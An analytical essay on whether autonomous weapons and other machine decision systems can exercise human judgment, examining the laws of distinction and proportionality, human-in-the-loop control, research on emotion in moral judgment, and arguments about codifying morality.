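# Whether machine decisions can contain human judgment: emotion, rules, human control and the law on oversight

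## The argument and the decisions it concerns

Many lawyers, philosophers and officials hold that people must make certain decisions themselves, above all decisions to kill. They say these decisions call for human judgment, meaning that a person weighs the particular case, including matters that no rule settles in advance. For example, a soldier at a checkpoint shouts at a man to stop, but the man keeps walking with his hands half raised and something metal in one of them. He may be surrendering or attacking, or he may be a farmer with a tool who did not understand the order. The soldier, who has a few seconds to decide whether to shoot, reads the man's pace and face, remembers what happened on this road last week, and perhaps hesitates because a mistake would be terrible. The dispute is over whether a machine could make that decision and, if so, whether it should.

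### What an autonomous weapon does

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. According to Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), the weapon's software searches sensor data, such as camera images, radar signatures or heat shapes, for a match with a target profile, a set of proxies like weight, heat or sound. When the software finds a match, the weapon fires without an operator approving or reviewing the shot. The user may have chosen the place and time, but no one has chosen the specific person attacked.

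Some weapons already work roughly this way. The Phalanx gun on US warships and Israel's Iron Dome shoot down incoming missiles, within tight limits on what they may fire at and where. The worry about judgment hardly applies to them, since a missile cannot surrender. It becomes serious when the target is a person or when people are near the target.

A remotely piloted drone differs from an autonomous weapon because a person, possibly on another continent, watches the picture, picks the target and fires. A decision support system recommends targets but leaves the attack to a person, so Human Rights Watch does not class it as an autonomous weapon. The organisation still treats these systems as a warning, because they rely on the same techniques an autonomous weapon would use. Some, for example, locate people through their mobile phones, although phone-mast data gives only a rough position and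 cannot show for certain who is holding the phone.

Human control over a machine's decision is usually described in terms of a loop. With a person "in" the loop, the weapon does nothing until that person acts; the encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) gives an ordinary pistol as the simplest case. With a person "on" the loop, the machine acts by itself while someone watches and can step in, as a driver can take over from cruise control. With people "out of" the loop, the machine selects and engages targets alone. The boundary between "on" and "out of" is unclear. A commander can always switch off a sentry gun that shoots at anything moving in a given area, yet *Warfare* classes the gun as out of the loop because it both selects and engages targets.

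Christof Heyns, a lawyer who was then the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, had already described this difficulty in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013). A supervisor may have the power to override a machine but be unable to use it effectively, because the machine decides in nanoseconds and on information the supervisor cannot access. People are then out of the loop in practice, even if official procedures give them control.

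The US definition avoids the problem by counting a weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further input, even when an operator supervises it (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). US policy also does not require a person in the loop. Horowitz complains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that Pentagon officials and world leaders often cite such a requirement, although it does not exist.

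### The two rules behind the examples

The soldier at the checkpoint is also applying law, which in an armed conflict is international humanitarian law, also called the law of war. Most of the debate concerns two of its rules, distinction and proportionality. Distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives, not on civilians. The law also protects fighters who are surrendering or too badly wounded to keep fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the military advantage the attacker anticipates. The standard is stricter outside armed conflict, where police may use lethal force only to protect life, and only as a last resort.

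Distinction is sometimes a sorting task, but in many current wars fighters wear no uniform and can be identified only by interpreting what they are doing. Proportionality seems harder to mechanise, because it compares unlike things and the value of a target changes as the fighting does. Military lawyers explain it with phrases such as "common sense", "good faith" and the "reasonable military commander".

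According to Heyns, a weapon that only returns fire on a traditional battlefield might satisfy these rules, but one that had to tell a civilian carrying a large piece of metal from a combatant in plain clothes might not. Heyns also reported other experts' suggestion that commanders judge proportionality, at least initially, while machines do other parts of the work.

### The argument in four steps

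Defenders of human judgment seldom set their case out in order. Put together from their writings, it runs:

1. Some decisions are legitimate only if someone makes them with human judgment.
2. That judgment depends on emotion.
3. Nobody can install emotion, or judgment that depends on it, in a machine.
4. So such decisions must stay with people.

If the premises are true, the conclusion follows, and it applies well beyond weapons. Heyns said most legal and moral codes assume that humans should decide when life "or other grave consequences" for people are at stake. He contrasted a machine calling the lines in a sports match with the judging of a court case. The same reasoning therefore appears in disputes over sentencing, welfare benefits, credit and policing.

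"Legitimate" in premise 1 has at least three possible meanings, and a reply that refutes the premise under one meaning may not refute it under another.

On the *outcome reading*, human judgment matters because it produces better decisions, so that fewer civilians die and fewer people are shot while surrendering. This is a prediction, so evidence can overturn it. Heyns set out the opposing case. Proponents of these weapons compare them with the soldiers they would replace, which is "not always a very high standard". A frightened soldier may shoot an unidentified figure at once to stay alive, while a robot can move closer and fire only after someone fires at it. If machines did comply better with the law, there might even be a duty to use them. So anyone who rests premise 1 on outcomes has to accept that good enough test results would turn the argument into one for using these weapons.

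The *process reading* is that a killing wrongs the victim unless somebody who understands what a life is worth has weighed the decision to take it. Test results have no bearing on this objection. Heyns called it an "overriding consideration", meaning that if it is inherently wrong for a machine to determine whom to kill, no level of technical competence can justify letting it do so. Human Rights Watch makes the same argument in terms of human dignity, and says its objection would hold even for a weapon that made no errors. The way people actually kill in war makes this reading harder to defend. Heyns wrote that delegation rules out a moment of deliberation "in those cases where it may be feasible", and the qualification matters because deliberation may not be feasible at a checkpoint.

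There is also an *answerability reading*, on which somebody must be able to answer for the death by giving reasons, taking blame and facing punishment. A robot can do none of this, and Heyns found problems with each human candidate he considered. Commanders are liable for subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known of them, but a commander may not understand a weapon's programming well enough for that test to work. A manufacturer employs many people, and probably none of them understands how all the parts interact. Still, Heyns listed possible solutions, including assigning responsibility before deployment and reviewing recordings of every lethal use.

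If those repairs worked, they would meet the demand for answerability but not the demand about process. Emotion also has almost no role in the argument about answerability. A commander who feels nothing can still stand trial, so someone whose real concern is answerability hardly needs premises 2 and 3.

### What its defenders claim about machines

Most writers who make the argument switch between these readings. They differ more sharply over premise 3. Some say that machines lack compassion and judgment, and others say that machines always will. The exact wording matters because the first claim supports a pause and the second supports a permanent ban.

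Heyns first described the advantages of machines. Typically they "would not act out of revenge, panic, anger, spite, prejudice or fear", and they do not rape. But life-and-death decisions in war "may require compassion and intuition", and while humans "at least might possess these qualities", robots "definitely do not". That claim is in the present tense, and Heyns left the future open when discussing proportionality, which Heyns said people widely understand "to involve distinctively human judgement". How far programmers can translate notions like common sense and good faith into code "remains to be seen", "now or in the future". Consistent with that uncertainty, Heyns asked states for national moratoria and an expert panel.

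The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that interprets the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, took the next step. In its General Comment No. 36, on the right to life, it refers to "autonomous weapon systems lacking in human compassion and judgment" and says that states should not develop such systems or put them into operation "unless it has been established that their use conforms with article 6", the article protecting life, and with other relevant international law. The wording could mean that all autonomous weapons lack compassion and judgment, or it could cover only those that lack them. On either reading, a state that established conformity would meet the condition for developing and using such weapons. In April 2018, at the meeting that adopted an introductory paragraph on new weapons, the chair, Yuji Iwasawa, had cautioned members to keep to what the law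 was and not what it should be (UN Geneva, *Human Rights Committee Continues to Discuss Draft General Comment*, 2018).

The General Comment is not independent of Heyns, although campaigners often cite it as a second authority beside him. The committee's footnote to the passage refers to his 2013 report. The phrase about compassion and judgment was already in the draft by July 2016, according to a meeting summary from UN Geneva (2016). By October 2018 Heyns was a member of the committee and was helping to edit the text, according to the UN Human Rights Committee's *Summary record of the 3553rd meeting* (2018).

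Human Rights Watch, a co-founder of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, has moved towards claiming that machines' limits are permanent. *Shaking the Foundations*, which it published in 2014, limited the claim to the near term, citing many roboticists' view that it was "highly unlikely in the foreseeable future" that robots could have qualities such as judgment and the ability to identify with humans. In its 2025 report, the organization makes claims of different strengths. It says that an autonomous weapons system might misread the signs of a threat "at least at this point", and that it "seems unlikely" that one "could ever" interpret information about people as well as a person does. It also says, without qualification, that such weapons "could never know physical or psychological suffering" and that many of the concerns about them are "intrinsic and immutable".

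These claims are about different things. Whether a system can read a face or a tone of voice is a question of performance, which engineers can test, while whether it suffers is a question of felt emotion. On suffering, Human Rights Watch relies on the computer scientist Amanda Sharkey, who argues that robots have no living bodies, so they cannot feel pain and therefore cannot empathise with anyone else's. Someone could accept this argument and still think that a machine might one day judge correctly whether the man at the checkpoint is surrendering. A permanent inability to feel does not imply a permanent inability to perform well unless good performance requires feeling, which premise 2 has to establish.

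Human Rights Watch calls for a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people, as well as any others that operate without meaningful human control. Such control means, roughly, that a person has enough understanding, time and power for the use of force to count as their own decision. In September 2026, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to adopt a draft text then under discussion in Geneva.

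Joanna Wilson, a lecturer in law at the University of the West of Scotland, makes emotion central in *AI, war and (in)humanity*, an essay on the Red Cross's law and policy blog. Wilson (2025) argues that emotions are "indispensable for effective and flexible moral evaluation" and that they prompt the empathy and caution that check violence. Combatants should feel deep inhibitions about attacking people who are not fighting, and these inhibitions "can arguably never be replicated algorithmically", however accurate machines become. Wilson is less sure about competence, calling a machine's ability to handle battlefield dilemmas "at best, unknown and, at worst, unlikely".

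Wilson concedes that emotion also leads to revenge killings, but replies that opaque AI systems are arguably no more predictable or reliable than people. This is a fair reply to anyone who promised reliability, but it does not address the point Heyns granted, because a machine can be unpredictable and still never take revenge. Wilson accepts military AI as long as it remains a tool that extends human decisions.

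Premise 2 comes in different strengths as well, sometimes from the same organisation. Human Rights Watch calls judgment and emotion "essential to lawfully using force" in the press release for its 2025 report, *Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). It is more careful in the report itself, which says that the right to life "does not require the exercise of compassion in particular", but that compassion, along with judgment, "can facilitate compliance with proportionality" and guard against excessive force. In an earlier Human Rights Watch report, compassion gives people the motive to treat others humanely, and judgment gives them the means to limit harm. If emotion is essential, a machine without it fails however well it is built. But if emotion only helps, or only supplies a motive, something else might do the same job, and anyone making the argument has to explain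 what emotion does when a person judges.

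## What emotion contributes to human judgment

Premise 2, that human judgment depends on emotion, could mean three things for the soldier at the checkpoint. Emotion might pick out what matters, as when alarm or pity draws the soldier's eye to the half-raised hands before any reasoning starts. It might motivate or restrain, as when dread of killing an innocent man makes the soldier hold fire for another second. Or it might be part of the judgment itself. On this view, which philosophers trace to David Hume, seeing cruelty as wrong partly consists in being repelled by it, so a person who called cruelty wrong but felt nothing would only be repeating what others say.

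Whether a machine could judge without emotion depends on what emotion contributes. If emotion picks out what matters, anything else that reliably picks out the same features would do. If emotion restrains people, a machine without panic or hatred may not need that restraint. Only the view that feeling is part of judging rules out an unfeeling machine however well it performs.

### The gambling task

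Much of the scientific case for emotion's role in judgment began with patients who had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes. These patients keep average intelligence and memory but make decisions that hurt their long-term interests, according to the review *Brain Neural Underpinnings of Interoception and Decision-Making in Alzheimer's Disease*. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio explained this with the somatic marker hypothesis. It holds that thinking about an option that has turned out badly before sets off a bodily signal, such as a tightening stomach, that steers the person away from it. Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2018) write in *Twenty Years After the Iowa Gambling Task* that an intact emotion system can help people decide rationally over the long term when they are uncertain.

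Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues built a card game to test the idea. The player starts with $2,000 and draws 100 cards from four decks. Each card in decks A and B pays $100 and each card in C and D pays $50, but some cards also carry a loss. After losses, every ten cards from A or B leave the player $250 down, while ten from C or D leave the player $250 up. Nobody tells the player this. Healthy people gradually moved to C and D, while the patients went on preferring A and B.

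The researchers also recorded skin conductance, which rises with slight sweating and serves as a measure of arousal. *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task* reports that the patients reacted when they won or lost, but did not develop the anticipatory reaction that would have distinguished good decks from bad. According to Damasio, they never learned because they lacked this signal. Under his hypothesis, reasoning can also play a part, but the emotional signal comes first and helps to produce the explicit knowledge.

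In 2004 Tiago Maia and James McClelland challenged that ordering. They repeated the game with more detailed questions and found that players who were choosing well could nearly always say which decks were better. If players already know this, the sweating could be a result of that knowledge. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah then pointed out in 2005 that the losses in decks A and B don't appear at first in the original game, so players must learn to like those decks and then change their minds. When they reordered the cards so that losses came early, patients with ventromedial damage did about as well as healthy people. That suggests the patients have trouble unlearning a preference, which need not mean they lack gut feelings.

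*Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* sets out the full payoff schedule. Every loss in deck C is $50 and falls on a card that also pays $50, so no card in that deck leaves the player worse off. Deck B loses money overall, but nine out of ten of its cards pay without any loss. A player might therefore settle on C because they dislike losing, or stay with B because it usually wins, and neither choice would reveal much about foresight.

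Even on Damasio's reading, the task gives weak support to premise 2. Someone with a pencil could solve it by keeping a running total for each deck. People may rely on feelings because they cannot keep such totals in their heads, but the task itself does not require feelings.

### Moral dilemmas

Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) studied judgements about killing in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*. They gave 50 written scenarios to six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, twelve patients with damage elsewhere in the brain and twelve healthy people. All six ventromedial patients had impaired skin responses to emotionally charged pictures, and a neuropsychologist, using interviews and family reports, rated five of them severely impaired in empathy, embarrassment and guilt. Their intellect was generally intact.

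Eighteen of the scenarios had no moral content. Eleven were "impersonal" dilemmas, such as turning a runaway boxcar away from five people and towards one. The other 21 were "personal" dilemmas, in which the harm was more direct, such as pushing someone off a bridge to stop the boxcar. The groups did not differ on the non-moral scenarios or the impersonal dilemmas. On the personal dilemmas, the ventromedial patients accepted the harmful act more often, and nearly all the difference came from some of these dilemmas.

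The comparison groups were nearly unanimous on eight personal dilemmas, including one about abandoning a baby to escape the burden of caring for it. The ventromedial patients also rejected the act in all eight. The other 13 dilemmas divided people, such as one in which a parent must smother a baby to save a group. On these, the patients' odds of saying yes were 4.7 times those of the healthy participants and 5.4 times those of the other brain-damaged patients. Independent raters had found the two sets equally emotional, so the strength of feeling a scenario normally provokes does not explain why the patients differed from the others only on the second set. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients fell back on explicit norms, which include both saving the most people and not harming anyone. When those norms agree, a person can reach the usual answer without the emotional response.

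Six patients is a small group, but *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* lists later studies that found the same pattern in people with frontal brain injuries and in people with a form of dementia that damages the frontal lobes. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) found the reverse in patients with damage to the hippocampus, a structure important for memory. These patients showed more arousal than the comparison group and were less likely to approve of sacrificing one person. In *Damage to ventromedial prefrontal cortex impairs judgment of harmful intent*, Young, Bechara and colleagues (2010) found that ventromedial patients were unusually lenient towards people who tried to hurt someone and failed. Soldiers have to care about intentions, but recognising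 a hostile intention is a different skill from condemning one.

The ventromedial patients still had some emotions. In a separate experiment, patients of this kind rejected unfair offers of money more often than healthy people did, which the researchers attributed to poorly controlled anger. Because the patients lacked some emotions and had too much of another, we cannot infer from the results how a judge with no emotions would answer.

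People also disagree about which answers are better. Proportionality decisions in war resemble the 13 divisive dilemmas, since they weigh deaths against a gain, and a commander who judged like these patients might accept civilian deaths more readily. Many people would take that as proof that the patients' judgment is defective. But the philosopher and psychologist Joshua Greene has argued that refusing to push the man off the bridge is irrational because people who refuse ignore the number of lives at stake. Someone who agrees with Greene could read the same data as showing that emotion impairs judgment. The experiment shows that emotion changes the answer, but showing that the change is an improvement requires a separate moral argument.

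Speaking to Science News for *Feeling Right from Wrong*, Damasio, a co-author of the 2007 study, concluded from it that some people settle such dilemmas purely by reasoning, some purely by feeling and some by combining the two. If people can judge by reason alone, emotion is not strictly essential to judgment even in humans.

### Knowing and caring

Psychopathy is a set of traits that includes lack of empathy, guiltlessness, dishonesty and poor impulse control. Psychopathic people therefore offer another test of whether moral judgment needs emotion. If it does, they should judge badly, but if emotion mainly supplies motivation, they should judge much as others do and then ignore their own judgments. Maaike Cima and colleagues argued in 2010 that psychopaths know right from wrong but do not care, after finding that psychopathic offenders answered sacrificial dilemmas much as other people did.

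Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, pooled 27 samples with 4,376 participants. Some studies used sacrificial dilemmas, in which researchers classed a willingness to kill one person to save several as atypical. Others asked people to rank reasons for acting, and researchers classed self-interested reasons as less developed than principled ones. The overall correlation between psychopathy and atypical judgment was 0.14, so psychopathy accounted for about 2% of the variation in scores. The correlation was 0.18 in published studies but indistinguishable from zero (0.03) in unpublished ones, so the overall figure may be too high.

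This seems to count against the claim that people cannot judge without emotion, but results varied greatly from study to study. Many of the samples also consisted of students or members of the public who filled in personality questionnaires, and few of those people would be psychopaths in the clinical sense. Marshall and colleagues found no sign that the type of sample changed the result, but their analysis had little power to detect such an effect.

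A smaller analysis of what people say matters to them morally found a clearer difference. Higher psychopathy correlated with less concern about harm (r = −0.26). In *Relations among psychopathy, moral competence, and moral intuitions in student and community samples*, Gay, Vitacco and colleagues found that people with higher psychopathy were less concerned about preventing harm but showed no deficit in moral judgment.

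Newer methods give some reason to doubt the "know but do not care" reading. In an ordinary dilemma, a person may agree to push the man because they care a lot about the five or because they do not mind killing the one, and their answer does not show which. The CNI model, described in the review *Beyond Trolleyology*, separately measures sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to moral norms and a general preference for doing nothing. People with stronger psychopathic traits are reliably less sensitive to norms and, in several studies, less sensitive to consequences too. So when psychopathic people agree to the killing, they may not be weighing the consequences at all. This is probably the best psychopathy evidence for premise 2, because the pattern appears in people's judgments about what is acceptable as well as in their decisions about what they would do.

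In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013) found that people with high levels of these traits differed from others in what they said they would do, but not in what they said was acceptable. In the patient study, Koenigs and colleagues had asked "Would you … in order to …?", which is a question about choice. Their patients may therefore have differed from others in what they could bring themselves to do, and less, or not at all, in what they thought right.

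Someone who thinks feeling is part of judgment can reply that psychopaths who give the correct answers only know what other people call wrong and are not making moral judgments of their own. No questionnaire can refute this reply, because correct answers do not count as evidence against it. But the reply weakens any argument for premise 1 that rests on outcomes. If a soldier or a machine can give the right answer and act on it without making a "genuine" judgment, a civilian is just as safe either way. Defining judgment to include felt emotion therefore helps only those who think the manner of deciding matters in itself.

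### The rationalist reply

The philosopher Joshua May argues in *Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind* (2018) that researchers have overstated emotion's role in moral judgment. People often get angry because they have already concluded that someone did wrong. For example, a reader of a news story about a stolen pension fund has to work out who took the money, and whether they meant to, before there is anything to be angry about. Brain scans can show activity in emotional regions during moral judgment, but not whether that activity causes the judgment or results from it, as Koenigs and colleagues also acknowledged.

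Psychologists have tried to show that feelings come before moral judgments by inducing feelings artificially. Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt used hypnosis to make people feel disgust at an arbitrary word, who then judged stories containing the word more harshly. May replies that such effects are slight and rarely turn a verdict of "permissible" into "wrong". Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin supported that view in 2015 with a meta-analysis of 50 experiments on disgust unrelated to the act being judged. They found a small effect, which disappeared once they corrected for journals' preference for positive results.

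The patient data are harder for a rationalist to explain. Koenigs and colleagues reasoned that if emotion merely follows judgment, people with damaged emotions should answer every scenario normally, but their patients did not do so on the 13 divisive dilemmas. May replies that brain damage and psychopathy disturb learning and reasoning as well as feeling, so the odd answers need not come from missing emotion. The reordered card game, where patients struggled with unlearning, gives this explanation some support. The explanation is less convincing for patients whose answers were abnormal only where harm to one person competed with the welfare of many.

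May accepts that emotion can help reasoning, for instance by drawing attention to a morally relevant fact. A cautious defender of premise 2 agrees, so their positions are surprisingly close. May denies only that moral judgments are made by feeling alone.

### Fear, revenge and restraint in war

All this evidence comes from people answering questions in safety. The dispute about war concerns how people act, and defenders of emotion stress that it restrains them. Valerie Morkevicius argued in the *Journal of Military Ethics* in 2014 that emotions play an "important and irreplaceable role in our ethical behaviour". In a passage that Wilson quotes, Morkevicius says that awareness of life's fragility makes people treat killing as morally serious, for their own sake as well as the victim's, "at least on our better days". Morkevicius therefore welcomes some of war's messiness and warns against systematising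 military decisions so far that an algorithm could make them.

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Ronald Arkin focuses on how emotion can impair soldiers' judgment. Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech who has designed software meant to keep weapons within the laws of war, expects robots to behave better than soldiers, though not perfectly. Like Heyns, he lists patience under threat and freedom from anger and panic among their advantages. He also expects them to avoid "scenario fulfilment", the habit under stress of fitting new information to existing beliefs, which may have contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

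Arkin's main evidence about soldiers is a US Army mental health survey from 2006. It covered 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*. About 10% reported mistreating noncombatants, which included theft, needless damage to property, and hitting or kicking. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the Marines agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect, and 17% thought that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Well over a third would allow torture in some circumstances. Respondents with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to report mistreating noncombatants as those with low levels.

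Gale Pollock, the army's acting surgeon general, interpreted the figures more charitably. According to Wood's (2007) paraphrase of the briefing in *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, Pollock told reporters that anger is normal in people who have seen friends killed, and that troops with such thoughts "did not act on them". That is a fair point about attitudes to torture, but it is hard to reconcile with the 10% who said they had mistreated someone.

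The link with anger is weaker evidence than Arkin needs, because angry soldiers had often seen more fighting, which also gives soldiers more opportunities for abuse. In *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011) tried to separate some of these factors in one brigade. Soldiers with post-traumatic stress disorder had roughly four times the odds of mistreating people, but this association disappeared after adjustment for combat exposure and other differences. Combat exposure was the only significant predictor left. However, only 28 soldiers in the analysis reported mistreatment, and it did not include anger as a factor. Arkin may well be right about rage, which veterans describe feeling after the loss of a friend, but these surveys do not isolate its effect.

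Warner and colleagues mainly tested a training session of 60 to 90 minutes, in which leaders showed their own troops clips from war films and discussed them. Before the training, 13.6% of the soldiers surveyed reported needlessly damaging property, compared with 5.0% of a new sample three to four months afterwards. Willingness to report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant rose from 36% to 59%. Hitting and kicking fell from 6.1% to 3.3%, though that drop could be due to chance. The researchers could not randomise, so something other than the training may have helped. But they note that conduct in the wider survey got worse with time in Iraq, so experience alone is an unlikely explanation. If the training worked, it changed soldiers' behaviour without removing their emotions, and a fair comparison would set robots against well-led soldiers rather than the soldiers of 2006.

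Arkin's other evidence does not fit well with the thesis that emotion is the problem. The list of reasons why people kill civilians includes revenge, but also calculated motives such as profit, strategic usefulness and the pre-emptive removal of people who might fight later. *Crimes of Dispassion* makes this objection, pointing out that systematic violence has marked colonial wars, ethnic cleansing and genocide. Arkin anticipates this and replies that such thinking is alien to AI and that nobody should build it in. But a government set on such a policy could use a machine that carried out its orders without sharing its reasoning, and an obedient machine feels no disgust that might make it refuse.

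Arkin also cites a wartime interview study in which only 15% of 400 American soldiers had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, though 80% had the chance. Historians have since disputed these numbers. Arkin takes them to show how hard it is to produce effective fighters, but Morkevicius could take them as evidence of the inhibition that machines lack. Morkevicius could also use Arkin's remark that soldiers who kill from far away can pretend they are not killing people, and feel no regret. If that makes atrocities easier, some emotional contact with the victim must have been holding people back.

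Nobody has counted both how often emotion leads soldiers to mistreat people and how often it restrains them. Surveys record soldiers who kick a prisoner, but hardly ever those who were about to and stopped because they felt ashamed. Warner and colleagues came close with one question. Before the training, 20 of 397 soldiers said that they had stopped a comrade from mistreating a noncombatant, while 34 said that they had seen mistreatment. The survey did not record why the 20 stepped in. They could have acted out of pity, discipline or worry about getting caught.

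Heller (2023) complains that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealised human who perceives accurately and understands rationally. The complaint is justified, but Arkin's robots are idealised too. Arkin expects them to have better sensors than people, yet lists reliable recognition of combatants among the "daunting problems remaining".

### A mistaken shooting and an angry judge

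Human judgment can go wrong even when nobody is cruel or out of control. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ray Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, describes a battle in the Khowst mountains in August 2009. Twenty hours into the fighting, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. Snipers with high-power scopes reported movement, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong location. One Ranger was wounded by a gunshot, and another nearly lost an eye to a ricochet. Ramos told the commander at once that it was "my decision and my responsibility".

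Ramos still wants people to make such decisions in close combat, where a child crouching by the road might be playing, hurt or planting a bomb. Ramos argues that soldiers infer intent from context, while a computer matches patterns, but accepts that software which combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome that day. The story is weak evidence for premise 2, because capable people read the context and were wrong, in a way that resembles Arkin's scenario fulfilment. It is better evidence for the answerability reading of premise 1, because Ramos could say within moments whose decision it was, and did not need to have judged well to do so.

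Hobbes thought that a good judge should set aside fear, anger, hatred, love and compassion, and the legal scholar Terry Maroney argues in *The Persistent Cultural Script of Judicial Dispassion* (2011) that lawyers still largely hold to that ideal. Maroney considers it unrealistic and sometimes harmful. Drawing on laboratory research, Maroney says that people who suppress a feeling spend mental effort hiding it, whereas a judge who admits to being angry can ask whether the anger fits the facts. *Angry Judges* (2012) defends anger that rests on an accurate view of a wrong and criticises anger that expresses contempt or prejudice. To tell the two apart, a judge needs some standard other than the anger itself. Maroney argues that human judges will have emotions anyway and should manage them well, but that is no reason to think that someone without emotions would have to judge badly.

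### How much of premise 2 survives

Human Rights Watch claims both that compassion helps people comply with the law and that emotion is essential. The evidence fits the first, more careful claim better. Emotion affects what people choose when moral considerations conflict, and it probably both provokes and prevents abuses in war. May's reply weakens the claim that feelings produce moral judgments, but it does not show that emotion plays no part in them.

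None of this shows that every good judge needs emotion. These studies all concern human beings, whose reasoning developed alongside their feelings and relies on them. To get from "people judge worse without emotion" to "nothing can judge well without it", a defender of premise 2 would have to show that no other process could do what emotion does in people, and experiments on patients cannot show that. The view that feeling is part of judgment avoids this problem, but only by giving up the claim that feeling makes decisions better.

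The patients' answers suggest where a substitute for emotion would have trouble. Explicit norms were enough to decide the eight dilemmas on which everyone agreed. The patients differed from other people when two norms conflicted and no further norm determined which took priority. A machine that works from written rules would have to decide those same cases, so its success would depend largely on whether anyone can write down how to decide them.

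## Writing judgment down as rules

Proportionality is the hardest rule to program into a weapon, because it requires a commander to weigh civilian harm against military gain but does not specify how.

### Why proportionality resists calculation

The full rule covers damage to civilian property as well as deaths and injuries, and the advantage must be "concrete and direct", according to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *International expert meeting report* on a 2016 meeting it helped to organise. To apply the rule, a commander has to forecast how many civilians the strike will kill and what destroying the target will gain, then decide whether the deaths are too many for the gain. Software can help with the forecasts, but the decision is harder because deaths and military gains have no common unit.

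In 2000 a committee advising the prosecutor of the ICTY, the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, discussed this problem when it reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing campaign. It thought some cases were easy: an army may not bomb a refugee camp just because people there are knitting socks for soldiers, but it may bomb an ammunition dump even if a farmer is ploughing nearby. Most cases are less clear, because the comparison is often "between unlike quantities and values". The committee listed questions that the rule leaves open, including how to weigh harm against advantage, what to count as harm, and how much danger commanders must expose their own troops to in order to spare civilians.

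The committee doubted that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would weigh these things the same way, or that commanders from different armies would always agree in close cases. It suggested that the "reasonable military commander" should decide their relative values. A court can apply that test by imagining how such a commander would judge, but the test does not supply numerical values that a programmer could use.

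The two sides of the comparison can also change within seconds. On 12 April 1999 a NATO aircraft launched a guided bomb at a railway bridge in the Grdelica gorge in Serbia. A passenger train reached the bridge while the bomb was in the air and was hit. The crew then aimed a second bomb at the other end of the bridge and hit the train again, because it had slid forward. At least ten people died. The committee considered the bridge a legitimate target and saw no basis for investigating the first bomb, but its members disagreed about whether the second was reckless. The bridge's military value was much the same for both bombs, but a train full of people was on it by the time of the second.

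De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020), in *Unreliable Protection*, tested whether experts agree on how much civilian harm is acceptable in war. They gave two wartime scenarios to 289 academics who study the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers and 960 members of the US public, according to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*. The academics and officers understood the principle in the abstract, and their answers changed with the relevant facts, but neither group came reasonably close to agreeing on an acceptable level of harm. Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian casualties than American officers did.

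Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, told the Israel Democracy Institute that they had hoped experts would supply the missing "coefficient", but the experts could not. Multiplying a target's military value by this coefficient would give the number of civilian deaths the target justifies.

### The argument from codifiability

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that the difficulty extends to all moral judgment. Their argument turns on codifiability, meaning whether someone could write a kind of judgment down so completely that a person without judgment could follow the rules and get the same answers. John Danaher, a legal scholar, reconstructs it in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should We Stop Killer Robots* (2015):

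1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgment only if moral judgment is codifiable.
2. Moral judgment is not codifiable.
3. So an autonomous weapon cannot exercise moral judgment.

Purves and his colleagues also assume, from just war theory (the ethics of war), that anyone who fights must be able to recognise moral reasons and act on them. If so, autonomous weapons should not fight.

For step 1, they argue that programmers build machines from step-by-step instructions, so a machine has no judgment beyond what those instructions contain. For step 2, they draw on John McDowell, who wrote in 1979 that however subtle a moral code was, "cases would inevitably turn up" in which applying it mechanically seemed wrong. Jonathan Dancy goes further and denies that good moral judgment relies on general principles at all. Other philosophers accept principles but say that people need judgment to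 use them. At the checkpoint, for example, someone has to decide whether half-raised hands count as surrendering before applying the rule that protects people who surrender. A definition of surrender would help, but someone would have to interpret its words too.

The Grdelica bombing illustrates McDowell's point. A rule against bombing a bridge with a passenger train on it is easy to write afterwards, but only once somebody has noticed that following the existing rules led to the wrong decision. The next failure will probably involve a situation that the new rule doesn't cover.

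Purves and his colleagues suggest that judgment might instead require consciousness, practical wisdom, or the ability to adjust principles and verdicts until they fit together, but they do not choose among these. They argue that no programmed robot could have any of them, and that their claims, if correct, "hold for future iterations of AI into perpetuity".

Danaher is not confident in either premise and thinks that claims about what AI can never do tend to be disproved. He also says that step 1 leaves out machines that infer their own principles from sample cases and machines that copy the workings of a human brain. Neither would need anyone to spell out the principles. The argument therefore applies most clearly to weapons that follow written rules.

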